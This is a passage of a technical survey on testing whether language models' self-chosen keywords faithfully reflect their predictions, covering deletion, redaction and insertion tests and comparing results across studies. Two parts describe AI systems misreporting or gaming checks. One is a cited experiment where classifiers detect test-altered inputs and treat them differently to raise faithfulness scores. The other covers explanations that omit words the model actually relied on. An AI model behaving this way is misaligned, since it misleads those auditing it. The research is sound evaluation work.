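String matching cannot check an explanation of an image or a heart recording. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the judge instead. The paper aims to measure whether explanations resemble expert reasoning in seven tasks, including reading the emotion in a Reddit comment and predicting sepsis. The judge, GPT-5-mini, first breaks each explanation into single claims. It then passes a claim only if the claim is supported by the input and directly explains the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims pass. Claims that fail stay in the calculation with a score of zero, so a model cannot improve its result by adding invented evidence.

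A judge of this kind can recognise "warmth" as a fair description of "a warm ending", and can reject "good" when the text says "not good". It also needs extra model calls and makes mistakes. Six annotators checked the results for 35 explanations, with two annotators per explanation. The step that filters claims and groups them by topic scored 0.871 out of 1 for accuracy, with half marks for partly correct results. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was only 0.402, where 1 is perfect, so people evidently find some of these decisions difficult too.

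The second condition, that a claim must explain the prediction, tests whether the claim is plausible, not whether it is faithful. GPT-5-mini is given only the claim, the input and the prediction. It has no information about how the other model reached its answer, so it can judge only whether the claim would be a sensible reason. The 76.8% figure also combines the two conditions, so it does not show how many rejected claims were absent from the input and how many were present but irrelevant.

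### Preventing absent words

Another approach is to prevent the model from naming words that are not in the text, or at least make it harder. Semin and colleagues compare several ways to make a model point to parts of its input. The table applies three of them to the film review, next to an ordinary list with a source filter. Redaction closely resembles what they call tagging.

| Method | What the model writes | Output grows with | Main remaining problem |
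|---|---|---|---|
| List and source filter | "superb, warm, heartfelt, brilliant" | The length of the keywords | The filter deletes reworded keywords and cannot tell repeated words apart |
| Numbered words | "9, 13" | The number of keywords | A wrong number selects a real but unintended word |
| Constrained decoding | "superb, warm" | The length of the keywords | The model may substitute a word it would not have chosen |
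| Redaction | The whole review with two words blanked out | The length of the text | A copying error makes it unclear which words the model meant |

#### Numbered words

The program puts a number before each word of the input, and the model answers with numbers. This produces the shortest output and identifies repeated words correctly, since each occurrence has its own number. Without visible numbers the method works badly, because models have no direct access to character or word positions. Semin and colleagues cite a propaganda study in which researchers asked for character positions, got inaccurate answers and went back to string matching.

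Even with visible numbers, the model can choose the wrong one. If it writes "10" instead of "9", the program returns "cast" instead of "superb", and a source filter will accept it because "cast" is in the review. Only a number above 14 would be an obvious error. The numbers also make the input longer and interrupt the text, which may make the model perform worse. The model may also label the numbered review differently from the plain one. Classifying the plain text first and asking for numbers in a second call avoids this, but doubles the number of calls.

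#### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding restricts which tokens a model can generate. Semin and colleagues developed a version called LogitMatch, which applies only while the model is writing a quoted phrase. The first token must occur in the input. After that, LogitMatch allows only the next token of the input or a closing quotation mark. If a review contains "warm ending" and the model has written "warm", it can write "ending" or close the quotation, but it cannot write "heartfelt", because "warm heartfelt" does not appear in the review.

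The restriction guarantees that the phrase is in the text, but not that it consists of whole words, because the model can stop after any token. If a review contained "heartfelt" and the model's vocabulary split it into "heart" and "felt", the model could return "heart" alone. Requiring phrases to begin and end at word boundaries would fix this.

A more serious drawback of constrained decoding is that it replaces absent words instead of removing them. If the model was about to write "heartfelt", which isn't in the text, the program forces it to choose another word, perhaps "ending". Every word in the finished list then appears in the text, and unless the program saves the blocked choices, there is no record that the model's first choice did not. A source filter keeps "heartfelt" in its log. Constrained decoding has one advantage under explain-then-predict, where the keywords come before the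 label, because it keeps absent words out of the context. A filter that runs on the finished answer deletes "heartfelt" only after it may have influenced the label.

LogitMatch works without further training of the model, but it requires control over the choice of each token. Semin and colleagues offer it for models that users run on their own computers. Businesses that use another company's model usually don't have that control.

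#### Redaction

The model can also return the whole text with the important words blanked out: "A Pixar film with a slow plot, a XXX cast and a XXX ending." The program then compares this copy with the original to find the missing words. In tagging, the model leaves the words in place and puts markers around them. Both methods show which occurrence of a word the model selected and keep the word in its context.

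They work only if the model copies everything else correctly. If it also left out "slow", the program could not tell whether the model had chosen that word or omitted it by mistake. Tagging is somewhat safer because the chosen words remain visible between their markers. The program can check that the rest of the text is unchanged and repeat the request if it is not.

Semin and colleagues tested tagging, numbering and matching on four tasks: finding names, grammatical errors, translation errors and patterns in random words. Tagging was the most reliable. Matching was competitive and used fewer tokens, and LogitMatch removed the mismatches without worsening the results. In these tasks the correct passages are known in advance, so the ranking may not hold when a model has to name the reasons for its own prediction.

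Redaction and tagging produce long outputs because the model has to copy the whole text. For the film review, it writes 14 words to identify two, and the extra length hardly matters. But the patient records in EviGen's autism task average about 101,000 tokens, and copying one to mark five phrases would be slow, expensive and very likely to introduce errors.

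## How can one test whether the listed words drove the prediction?

The most direct way is to change the text and run the model again. If the listed words drove the prediction, removing them should weaken it. Unlike a source filter, this test requires access to the model, because each altered text needs a new prediction.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and flip rate

Two common measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that support their predictions with extracts from the text. Let *x* be the text, *K* the listed words, and *f* the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text. If that label was "positive", *f* is the probability of "positive" for every altered version of the text too.

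- comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *K*)
- sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(only *K*)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model became less confident without the listed words. For sufficiency, a low score is good, and zero means the model is as confident in the label with only the listed words as with the whole text.

The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when the listed words are masked. It is a blunt measure because it uses only labels. A fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.92 to 0.51 does not count as a flip, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does.

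In the film example, the source filter left the list "superb, warm". Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Fall from the full review |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.92 | – |
| Without "superb" and "warm" | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Only "superb" and "warm" | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Without "Pixar" | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The list's sufficiency score of 0.02 is almost perfect, but its comprehensiveness score of 0.06 is very poor. "Pixar", which the model did not list, scores 0.44 on comprehensiveness. Removing it also flips the label to "negative", because there are only two labels and the probability of "positive" falls below 0.5.

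The measures give different results because they test different claims. Sufficiency tests whether the two words are enough to produce the label on their own. "Superb" and "warm" are positive in almost any review, so a sentiment classifier would probably label the pair positive even if it had not relied on them in this review. Comprehensiveness tests whether the label depended on them in this review, and it depended far more on "Pixar".

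The last two rows show a second reason. The review without "Pixar" still contains "superb" and "warm" but scores only 0.48, while those two words alone score 0.90. Keeping only the listed words also removes "slow plot", the one criticism in the review. A list can therefore do well on sufficiency partly because the test removes the evidence against the label.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, if the model gave its predicted label a probability of 0.70 when shown only "Pixar", that word's sufficiency would be 0.22. Sufficiency would then favour "superb, warm", while comprehensiveness would favour "Pixar". Sufficiency can also conflict with another measure, the share of important words that one must remove to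 change the label. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, cites a finding that the explanations that do best on this measure may do worst on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no measure is correct for every purpose, because a list of words could mean that the prediction depended on those words or that they are enough to produce it. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier favours a particular studio needs to test the first claim, using comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is more useful to someone who wants a short extract that would still get the same label. DeYoung and colleagues themselves called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

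### The redaction check

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. Madsen and colleagues designed a check for such models that needs only labels. For sentiment, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model to classify the text. The prompt explains that some words may be redacted, and allows the answers "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown".
2. Separately, ask for the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
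3. Have a program replace the listed words in the text with [REDACTED].
4. Open a fresh session and classify the redacted text, using the prompt from step 1.
5. Count the list as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text.

The test uses a fresh session because the original review would otherwise still be in the model's context, and the model could classify that instead. It includes an "unknown" option because the model would otherwise have to guess once the evidence is redacted, and a faithful list would fail the test if the guess matched the original label. The prompt is the same before and after redaction so that adding the "unknown" option can't be what changes the label.

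In the film example, step 4 gives the model "A Pixar film with a slow plot, a [REDACTED] cast and a [REDACTED] ending." If the model still answers "positive", the list fails the test. How much that failure means depends on which words the model was asked to list. Madsen and colleagues asked for every word the classification needs, so a list without "Pixar" does not meet their request. Tan and colleagues asked for the three most important words, and a list could name all three correctly and still fail because other words also supported the label.

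The program can redact only words that it finds in the text, so it would skip "heartfelt" and "brilliant". Like any deletion test, this check effectively includes a source filter, so it provides no evidence about hallucinated keywords.

The check also sets no limit on the number of words, so a model could pass with a useless list of all 14 words in the review. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem when the model does the redacting itself, but they did not see models redact whole texts in practice. Fayyaz and colleagues avoid it by masking no more words than human annotators marked in the same text.

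Tests also differ in which texts they include. Madsen and colleagues score only the texts that the model classified correctly. Fayyaz and colleagues object that this can exclude more than half of a dataset, so they score every text. Scoring every text seems better for auditing, because people often want an explanation when the model has made a mistake.

A failed check shows only that one prompt produced an unfaithful list, and another prompt might produce a more faithful one. Madsen and colleagues therefore vary the wording, for instance asking what "you" or "a human" would answer. They still consider even one failing prompt a serious problem, because ordinary users phrase their requests in many ways and may not question the explanation they get.

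### Insertion tests

Researchers can also add a word to the input and check whether the explanation includes it. A faithful explanation should include the added word if and only if adding it changed the answer.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. Most of the results sounded odd, so they had a language model rate how natural each one was and kept the top 5%. They ran the model on each altered text in a fresh context and compared the new label with the old one. An explanation counted as mentioning the inserted word if it contained the word's letters in sequence or a word with the same stem. This check misses synonyms, as would a source filter with the same rules.

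Two of their examples come from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, which was asked how pairs of sentences relate. One pair included the sentence "A teacher is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip". Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the explanation mentioned "exultantly". In the other, adding "greyish" before "building" changed the answer from "neutral" to "entailment", but the explanation said only that a man was sweeping the ground, which implied that he was outdoors, so a reader could not have guessed from it that "greyish" changed the answer.

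Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, sort the outcomes into four groups by whether the label changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. The counts below, for 100 insertions, are invented.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Label changed** | 15 | 5 |
| **Label did not change** | 8 | 72 |

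An older measure, the Counterfactual Test, uses only the first row. Here the explanations mention 15 of the 20 words that changed the label, or 75%. A model could score 100% by repeating the entire input in every explanation. Phi-CCT, short for phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test, prevents this by using all four cells. If *a* and *b* are the counts in the first row and *c* and *d* those in the second, then:

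Phi-CCT = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

For the table, this is (15 × 72 − 5 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 23 × 77), or about 0.62. A score of 1 means that the explanations mention an inserted word exactly when it changed the label, and 0 means that mentions are unrelated to label changes. If a model mentions every word or none, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which Cheah and colleagues treat as a correlation of zero.

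Phi-CCT simplifies a test from *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Phi-CCT records only whether the prediction changed, so it needs only text. Siegel and colleagues found that the simpler score accounts for 92% of the variation in the original one.

Phi-CCT depends on how often insertions change the label, which is a weakness because random words rarely change it. In one of the tasks Siegel and colleagues used, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. If the same were true for the explanations in the table, and they still mentioned 75% of the words that changed the label and 10% of the others, Phi-CCT would fall from 0.62 to about 0.24, although the explanations would be no worse. Cheah and colleagues avoid this by choosing insertions so that half of them change the label. Siegel and colleagues propose another score, F-AUROC,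 which compares the two mention rates directly across explanations of different lengths. It runs from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about which words mattered, to 1.

Insertion tests also don't measure how an explanation uses a word, as *The Probabilities Also Matter* points out, so an illogical explanation gets full credit if it mentions the right words. This matters less for keyword lists, which contain no reasoning. But an inserted word that changed the label may still be missing from a list limited to three words, because three others mattered more.

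For someone checking a particular list, the larger limitation is that an insertion test covers only the words that researchers add. It can show that a model usually mentions added words that influence its prediction, but not whether "superb" influenced the label of the film review. It is better suited to checking for a known source of bias. For example, Cheah and colleagues also inserted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" to see whether the model would report following them.

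### Objections to deletion tests

#### Masked text is unlike normal text

Deleting the listed words can leave a sentence that a reviewer would not write, such as "A Pixar film with a slow plot, a cast and a ending." If the model then becomes less confident, the cause may be the broken grammar rather than the missing words. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may refuse to answer when a text looks unnatural. Fayyaz and colleagues cite evidence that different ways of removing words lead to very different conclusions about which words matter.

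Markers such as [REDACTED] are a partial remedy, since they keep the sentence's structure and the prompt can explain them. Madsen and colleagues tested whether the markers themselves caused problems by having the model write the redacted version, arguing that text the model produced is normal for it. The results were similar to those for text redacted by a program. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because both versions contain the same unusual markers.

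Another remedy is to train the model on shortened texts so that they are no longer unusual inputs for it. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) measures sufficiency by retraining on the selected words alone. But the retrained model is not the one that made the original prediction. Retraining is also impractical for a company that rents access to someone else's model.

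A model's behaviour on altered text can even be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a procedure to existing classifiers that detects which texts a test has altered and treats them differently. In a task about the results of medical trials, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for words chosen by attention weights and from 0.05 to 0.65 for words chosen at random. The classifiers' performance on ordinary texts did not change. A language model is unlikely to contain such a procedure by accident, but the experiment shows a high score can come entirely from how a model handles altered text.

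#### Redundant words hide each other's influence

Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "warm", and either word would be enough for the model to classify it as positive. Removing only one of them doesn't change the classification, because the other remains. Testing the words one at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered.

Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem in credit decisions, where US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter. Correcting one factor at a time can also overstate the effects. In another of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Correcting either one removes all 4 points,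 so the two effects appear to total 8 points.

The usual solution is to remove all the listed words at once, as comprehensiveness does. This deals with redundancy within the list, but a word outside the list can still support the same prediction. In the film example, "Pixar" may have kept the score at 0.86 after "superb" and "warm" were removed. A low comprehensiveness score therefore shows that the model did not need the listed words, though they may still have influenced the prediction.

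One way to look for this is to remove all three words together. The separate falls of 0.06 and 0.44 add up to 0.50. If removing all three lowered the score by 0.70, the extra 0.20 would suggest that the list and "Pixar" provided overlapping evidence, so that each partly made up for the other's removal. Part of the excess might instead come from the probability scale, since probabilities near 1 change little until the evidence becomes quite weak.

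Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since the 14 words of the review have 16,384 possible subsets. The attribution method LIME therefore removes random groups of words and estimates each word's contribution from the resulting predictions. When Huang and colleagues used it on ChatGPT, they needed an average of 183 altered copies and about 20 minutes per explanation, even for short reviews.

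#### Confidence stated in words is coarse

If a model does not return probabilities, researchers can ask it to state its confidence, but the stated values tend to be round numbers. Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the sentence "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" and removed one word at a time. The stated confidence stayed at 0.9 without "ever", fell to 0.8 without "greatest", and was still 0.8 when little more than "One of the movies" was left.

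Across all their reviews, removing a single word did not change the stated number for 82.6% of words under explain-then-predict, and for 54.5% when the model predicted first. Those words may have had an influence too small to change a rounded number. In the film example, rounding to one decimal place would turn 0.92, 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.9. The list would then score zero on both measures, while removing "Pixar" would still lower the number by 0.4.

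The best solution is to use the model's actual probabilities where they are available. However, these can also be uninformative. Siegel and colleagues point out that under explain-then-predict, the label's probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 because the explanation is already in the context. The redaction check doesn't use numbers. A third option is to run the same prompt many times with some randomness and count how often the model gives each label. The resulting percentage is finer-grained than a stated confidence but takes many more calls.

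#### Outputs vary between runs

The same model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt, so Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single run is not conclusive evidence of faithfulness. They also note that a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change an answer. If a label changes after words are masked, the change may therefore be unrelated to those words.

Most of the studies here reduce variation between runs by making the model choose the most likely token at each step, but this does not address its sensitivity to small edits. Researchers can account for both by running the unchanged texts several times, running versions with harmless edits, and counting how often the label flips. If it flips in 4% of those cases, a flip rate of 6% after masking the listed words is weak evidence that the words mattered.

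### Controls

A deletion test score means little without a comparison. Fayyaz and colleagues use three controls, masking random words, words chosen by people, or the whole input.

#### Random words

Masking random words damages the text about as much as masking the same number of listed words, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the particular words from the effect of masking in general. In the film example, there are 91 ways to choose two of the 14 words, and 13 of them include "Pixar". Even if no other word had any effect, masking random pairs would lower the score by 0.44 × 13/91, or about 0.06, on average. The model's list also scored 0.06 on comprehensiveness, so it did no better than chance on that measure.

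This control can be too easy to beat. Six of the 14 words in the review are "a", "with" or "and", and masking them removes almost no information. A list of adjectives would probably do better than random words even if the model had chosen the wrong adjectives. Drawing the random words only from nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs would make the comparison fairer.

#### Human-chosen words

Annotators can mark the words that justify the correct label. If masking these words changes the model's predicted label much more often than masking the words the model listed, the list left out words that the model depended on. If masking either set rarely changes the label, the list may not be at fault, since few small sets of words may be able to change it.

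The words people choose can't serve as the correct answer for grading the model, though. Annotators would probably mark "superb" and "warm" in the film review but not "Pixar", since few people would call a studio's name a reason for a positive label. Their list would then score 0.06, the same as the model's, which also omits "Pixar".

#### Masking everything

Some models give the same answer whatever the text contains. Before further training, Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the sentence pairs that Fayyaz and colleagues used. For Llama-2 and Mistral, masking every word of the input changed fewer than 2% of the labels on that task and on a fact-checking task. When a model hardly uses the text, masking even perfectly chosen words will rarely flip its label, so the flip rate cannot distinguish good lists from bad ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues point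 out that such a result can still count against an explanation. If a model names certain words as its reasons but gives the same label without them, its answer probably didn't depend on those words.

Masking part of a text can change more labels than masking all of it, so the result for a fully masked text is not an upper limit for other lists. On the fact-checking task, masking everything changed 1.7% of Mistral's labels, while masking random words changed 12.2%. This is probably because a model with no text to read gives its usual label, which it had already given in most cases. A partly masked text can still lead it to a different label.

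The sufficiency test needs a similar control, the model's prediction for an empty text. In the film example, the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.90 from "superb" and "warm" alone. If it gave "positive" a probability of 0.88 for an empty review, the two words would have added only 0.02.

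## What have the tests found?

In the study with the most complete controls, keywords a model listed on request usually affected its prediction more than random words did, but less than the words the best attribution method picked. Other studies found requested keywords about as good as attribution methods, or good for one model and poor for another. Much of this disagreement comes from the tests themselves. The results from 2023 and 2024 are also out of date, because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

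### Early tests on ChatGPT and open models

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the most important words in 100 film-review sentences. In the first, ChatGPT listed the words on request. In the second, it scored every word and the researchers took the highest-scoring ones. The other two were LIME and occlusion, a simpler attribution method that removes one word at a time and records how much the model's stated confidence changes. The researchers measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the flip rate for each set of words.

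| Source of the words | Order | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List on request | Label first | 0.11 | 0.25 | 31% |
| Model's scores for every word | Label first | 0.11 | 0.30 | 29% |
| Occlusion | Label first | 0.11 | 0.29 | 17% |
| LIME | Label first | 0.18 | 0.26 | 31% |
| List on request | Keywords first | 0.10 | 0.27 | 34% |
| Model's scores for every word | Keywords first | 0.11 | 0.32 | 32% |
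| Occlusion | Keywords first | 0.16 | 0.34 | 29% |
| LIME | Keywords first | 0.17 | 0.28 | 40% |

Huang and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. LIME's words did best on comprehensiveness in both orders, while the requested list did best on sufficiency, though only by 0.01. One would expect this pattern if ChatGPT simply listed strongly positive or negative words, like "superb" and "warm" in the film example. But the differences are small, and with 100 sentences, a gap of six flips could easily be chance.

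The keyword explanations did about as well as LIME, but this is weak evidence in their favor because LIME itself did not seem to work well. Both LIME and occlusion relied on ChatGPT's coarse stated confidence. The four methods chose very different words but got similar scores, and Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may have been unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. They did not delete random words for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 31% comes from simply losing a fifth of a short sentence.

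ChatGPT was also less accurate when it had to list keywords, but later models were not. In the 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled 99% of film-review sentences correctly whether or not it had to list keywords. LLaMA3-70B, an open model, scored 94% without keywords and 96% with them.

Madsen and colleagues applied their redaction check to five open models: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The models classified film reviews, answered multiple-choice questions about stories and simple questions about where a character was, and decided whether one text followed from another.

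The large Llama 2 model gave faithful keyword lists for the location questions and for deciding whether one text followed from another, but not for film reviews or stories. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral model did far better than every other model. The small Llama 2 and Falcon models did very poorly overall. Rewording the prompt made little difference to the large Llama 2 model, so poor wording probably doesn't explain its failures. The answers to the location questions are easy to explain because they depend on only two words, a person and a place.

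The ranking changed when the models themselves blanked out the important words instead of listing them. The large Falcon model then did much better than the others on film reviews and stories, but worse than the small Falcon model on the location questions. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general, because a model that explains itself well on one task may fail on another.

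However, these results don't show how well the models chose their words. The models could list any number of words, and a longer list is more likely to pass. Mistral may therefore have led on film reviews partly because its lists were longer. Redacting the same number of random words would have shown how much length mattered.

### Label collapse

Fayyaz and colleagues think that poor classification explains much of this variation between models and tasks. A model that does a task badly may give nearly the same label whatever the text contains, a problem called label collapse. Masking even well-chosen words then changes few labels.

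One of the tasks was e-SNLI, in which a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Mistral 7B was right for 31% of the pairs, and Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B for 38%. Masking every word in the pair changed none of Mistral's or Llama 2's answers.

Like Llama 2, Llama 3 usually answered "entailment", but masking the whole text changed 79% of its labels. It evidently reacted to missing text, even though its answers to complete sentences were little better than guesses. Masking the whole text is therefore a useful check for label collapse, but it misses some cases.

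A second task, FEVER, is to decide whether a passage of evidence supports or refutes a claim. Masking random words changed 12.7% of Llama 3's labels, while masking the words that people had marked as evidence changed only 1.3%. The flip rate is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality here.

Fayyaz and colleagues dealt with the problem by fine-tuning the models (training them further on the task), using 5,000 examples each for e-SNLI and FEVER. After this training, masking everything in e-SNLI changed 69% of Mistral's labels and 57% of Llama 2's. Flip rates on e-SNLI also tended to rise with accuracy over ten rounds of training, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.68.

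On the third task, MedicalBios, in which a model reads a short biography and identifies the person's medical occupation, further training instead made the models' labels harder to flip. The models were already right for 83% to 90% of the biographies before this training. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to use more cues, so the remaining words could still support the same label. A low flip rate can therefore mean that a model ignores the text or uses many parts of it.

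### Keywords compared with other words

The next table gives the flip rates after fine-tuning. Every method had the same limit on the number of words, except in the last column, where the researchers masked everything. The "Gradient" method ranks words by their gradients alone, while Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the word's internal representation.

| Task and model | Requested keywords | Random words | Attention | Gradient | Input×Gradient | Human-chosen words | Whole text |
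|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral 7B | 16.3% | 27.0% | 43.7% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 50.0% | 68.7% |
| e-SNLI, Llama 2 7B | 33.0% | 26.7% | 31.3% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 50.0% | 57.3% |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 8B | 22.3% | 28.3% | 29.7% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 81.3% |
| FEVER, Mistral 7B | 7.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 18.7% | 23.0% |
| FEVER, Llama 2 7B | 8.3% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
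| FEVER, Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 8.7% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 29.7% |
| MedicalBios, Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 2.7% | 12.4% | 15.9% | 16.8% | 14.2% | 85.0% |
| MedicalBios, Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 5.3% | 14.2% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 72.6% |
| MedicalBios, Llama 3 8B | 16.1% | 0.9% | 10.7% | 15.2% | 18.8% | 22.3% | 73.2% |

Input×Gradient beat the requested keywords in all nine rows. The gap was large on e-SNLI, where Input×Gradient changed 46.0% of Llama 3's labels and the requested keywords changed 22.3%. The gap was often small on the other tasks. For Llama 3 on MedicalBios, it was about three biographies, and two of the three attribution methods did slightly worse than the requested keywords.

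In seven rows, the requested keywords also did better than random words. The exceptions are Mistral and Llama 3 on e-SNLI. Llama 3's shortfall of six percentage points on 300 sentence pairs could be partly chance, but Mistral's shortfall of almost eleven points is too large to dismiss as chance.

An earlier example suggests how a model's own choice of keywords could be worse than a random one. Given one sentence about five children playing and another about ten, Llama 3 listed "children" and "playing", which appear in both sentences. Masking them leaves "five" and "ten", so the contradiction is still visible. A random choice would sometimes include one of the numbers.

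Fine-tuning made the deletion test usable, but it may also have made the requested lists worse. The researchers trained the models to give labels, not to explain them. On e-SNLI, the overlap between Llama 3's lists and human-chosen words fell from 43.1 to 30.0 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and random words score 26.5. The overlap for Input×Gradient rose from 44.6 to 49.2. Llama 2's lists changed least, from 45.7 to 44.3, and it was the only model whose requested keywords beat random words on this task. Fayyaz and colleagues also suspect that listed words that weren't in the source text and lists of the wrong length lowered the scores for requested keywords.

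The MedicalBios results from before fine-tuning avoid both problems because the models already did the task well and the researchers had not yet changed them.

| Model before fine-tuning | Requested keywords | Random words | Input×Gradient | Human-chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.3% | 5.5% | 28.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.6% | 15.9% | 37.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 4.5% | 28.8% | 40.5% |

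These figures are probably the most informative in the study. Llama 3's keywords changed eight times as many labels as random words did, more than Input×Gradient's and nearly as many as the words people chose. For the other two models, Input×Gradient did clearly better than the model's own keywords. The test used only about 100 biographies, so Llama 3's lead over Input×Gradient comes from eight or nine texts. Its lead over random words is far too large to be chance, so at least this model's keywords contained information about what influenced its labels.

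Human-chosen words had the highest flip rate in all three rows here and in seven of the nine rows after fine-tuning. People marked the words that determine the correct answer, and a model that usually answers correctly is likely to need many of those words, so the high flip rates don't mean that people knew how the models worked.

### Two smaller studies from 2024

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 1.1. The models sorted 200 titles of food recalls by hazard, such as allergens or chemicals, and labelled 200 excerpts from film reviews. After each answer, the researchers asked in the same chat for the most important words or phrases. For an excerpt saying that a film gave hints of being a blast, Llama 3 answered "negative" and gave "Alas, these are only hints"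 as its reason.

Randl and colleagues checked such answers by masking the text in steps of 20%, once starting with the most important words and once with the least important. If an explanation is faithful, the label should change early in the first test and late in the second. They also compared the requested phrases with attribution scores from each model's gradients and attention. They concluded that the phrases can agree well with human judgment but don't fully or accurately follow the model's decision process. Asking the model to rewrite the text so that its answer would change could give more faithful explanations, but each rewrite needs checking.

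This test puts short lists at a disadvantage. An attribution method ranks every word, while a requested phrase only separates the chosen words from the rest, so once the program has masked the phrase, it has to pick the remaining words at random. Most food recalls had only one or two important words, so random choices could begin within the first step. The models also sorted the recalls poorly, scoring between 0.30 and 0.36 out of 1, so low accuracy may have affected these results as it did those of Fayyaz and colleagues.

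Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, compared two OpenAI models on questions about Wikipedia passages. The models wrote out a line of reasoning, then the most important words from the passage, then a short answer. To find out which parts of the passage mattered, the researchers did the following:

1. They split the passage into three parts and kept each part from which the model could answer correctly on its own.
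2. They divided each of these parts into five groups of words and masked one group at a time.
3. They counted a group as necessary if the answer became wrong without it.

Half of a keyword list's score depended on whether at least one keyword fell in a part of the text that was enough to answer the question. The other half depended on the share of necessary word groups that contained a keyword. GPT-3.5 scored 0.653 and GPT-4o scored 0.691, but on only 62 questions, because the procedure often found no necessary words or no sufficient part. The difference is equivalent to full scores on little more than two questions. Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis call the results preliminary.

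The scores are also inflated. A list with a single keyword in the right third of the passage gets 0.5, so a score of 0.653 could mean that GPT-3.5's keywords covered only 31% of the necessary groups. A keyword also gets credit for a group even when a different word in that group was the one that mattered.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

#### Hate speech in Portuguese

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese* (Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva, 2026) used a collection of 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive. LLaMa3 8B and Gemma3 12B labelled comments and then listed the words that justified each label. The researchers deleted the listed words and had the same model label what was left. They also tested random forest and XGBoost, two older kinds of classifier that combine many decision trees, by deleting random words, words that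 people marked, and words that LIME or SHAP chose.

The table shows each classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | Deleted words | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa3 8B | Its own keywords | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Gemma3 12B | Its own keywords | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | Random words | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | Human-chosen words | 0.79 | 0.54 |
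| Random forest | SHAP's words | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | Random words | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| XGBoost | Human-chosen words | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost | SHAP's words | 0.79 | 0.42 |

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME are more faithful than explanations from language models. They also point out that deleting random words brought the older classifiers' scores at least as close to 0.50, the level of a coin toss, as deleting keywords brought the language models' scores. But the language models started from higher scores. Deleting their keywords lowered their scores by 21 and 22 points, slightly more than the 18 and 19 points the older classifiers lost when random words were deleted.

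Neither comparison is fair, because the keywords and the random words came from tests on different classifiers. A language model may be able to recognise an insulting comment from words that a random forest would ignore. The number of deleted words also differed. The language models listed 2.5 to 4.2 words on average, while the random control deleted up to seven from comments that average 12 to 15 words. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers tried several settings and reported the one that lowered the score most. Deleting random words before giving the comments to LLaMa3 and Gemma3 would have shown whether the models' own keywords were any better than random ones.

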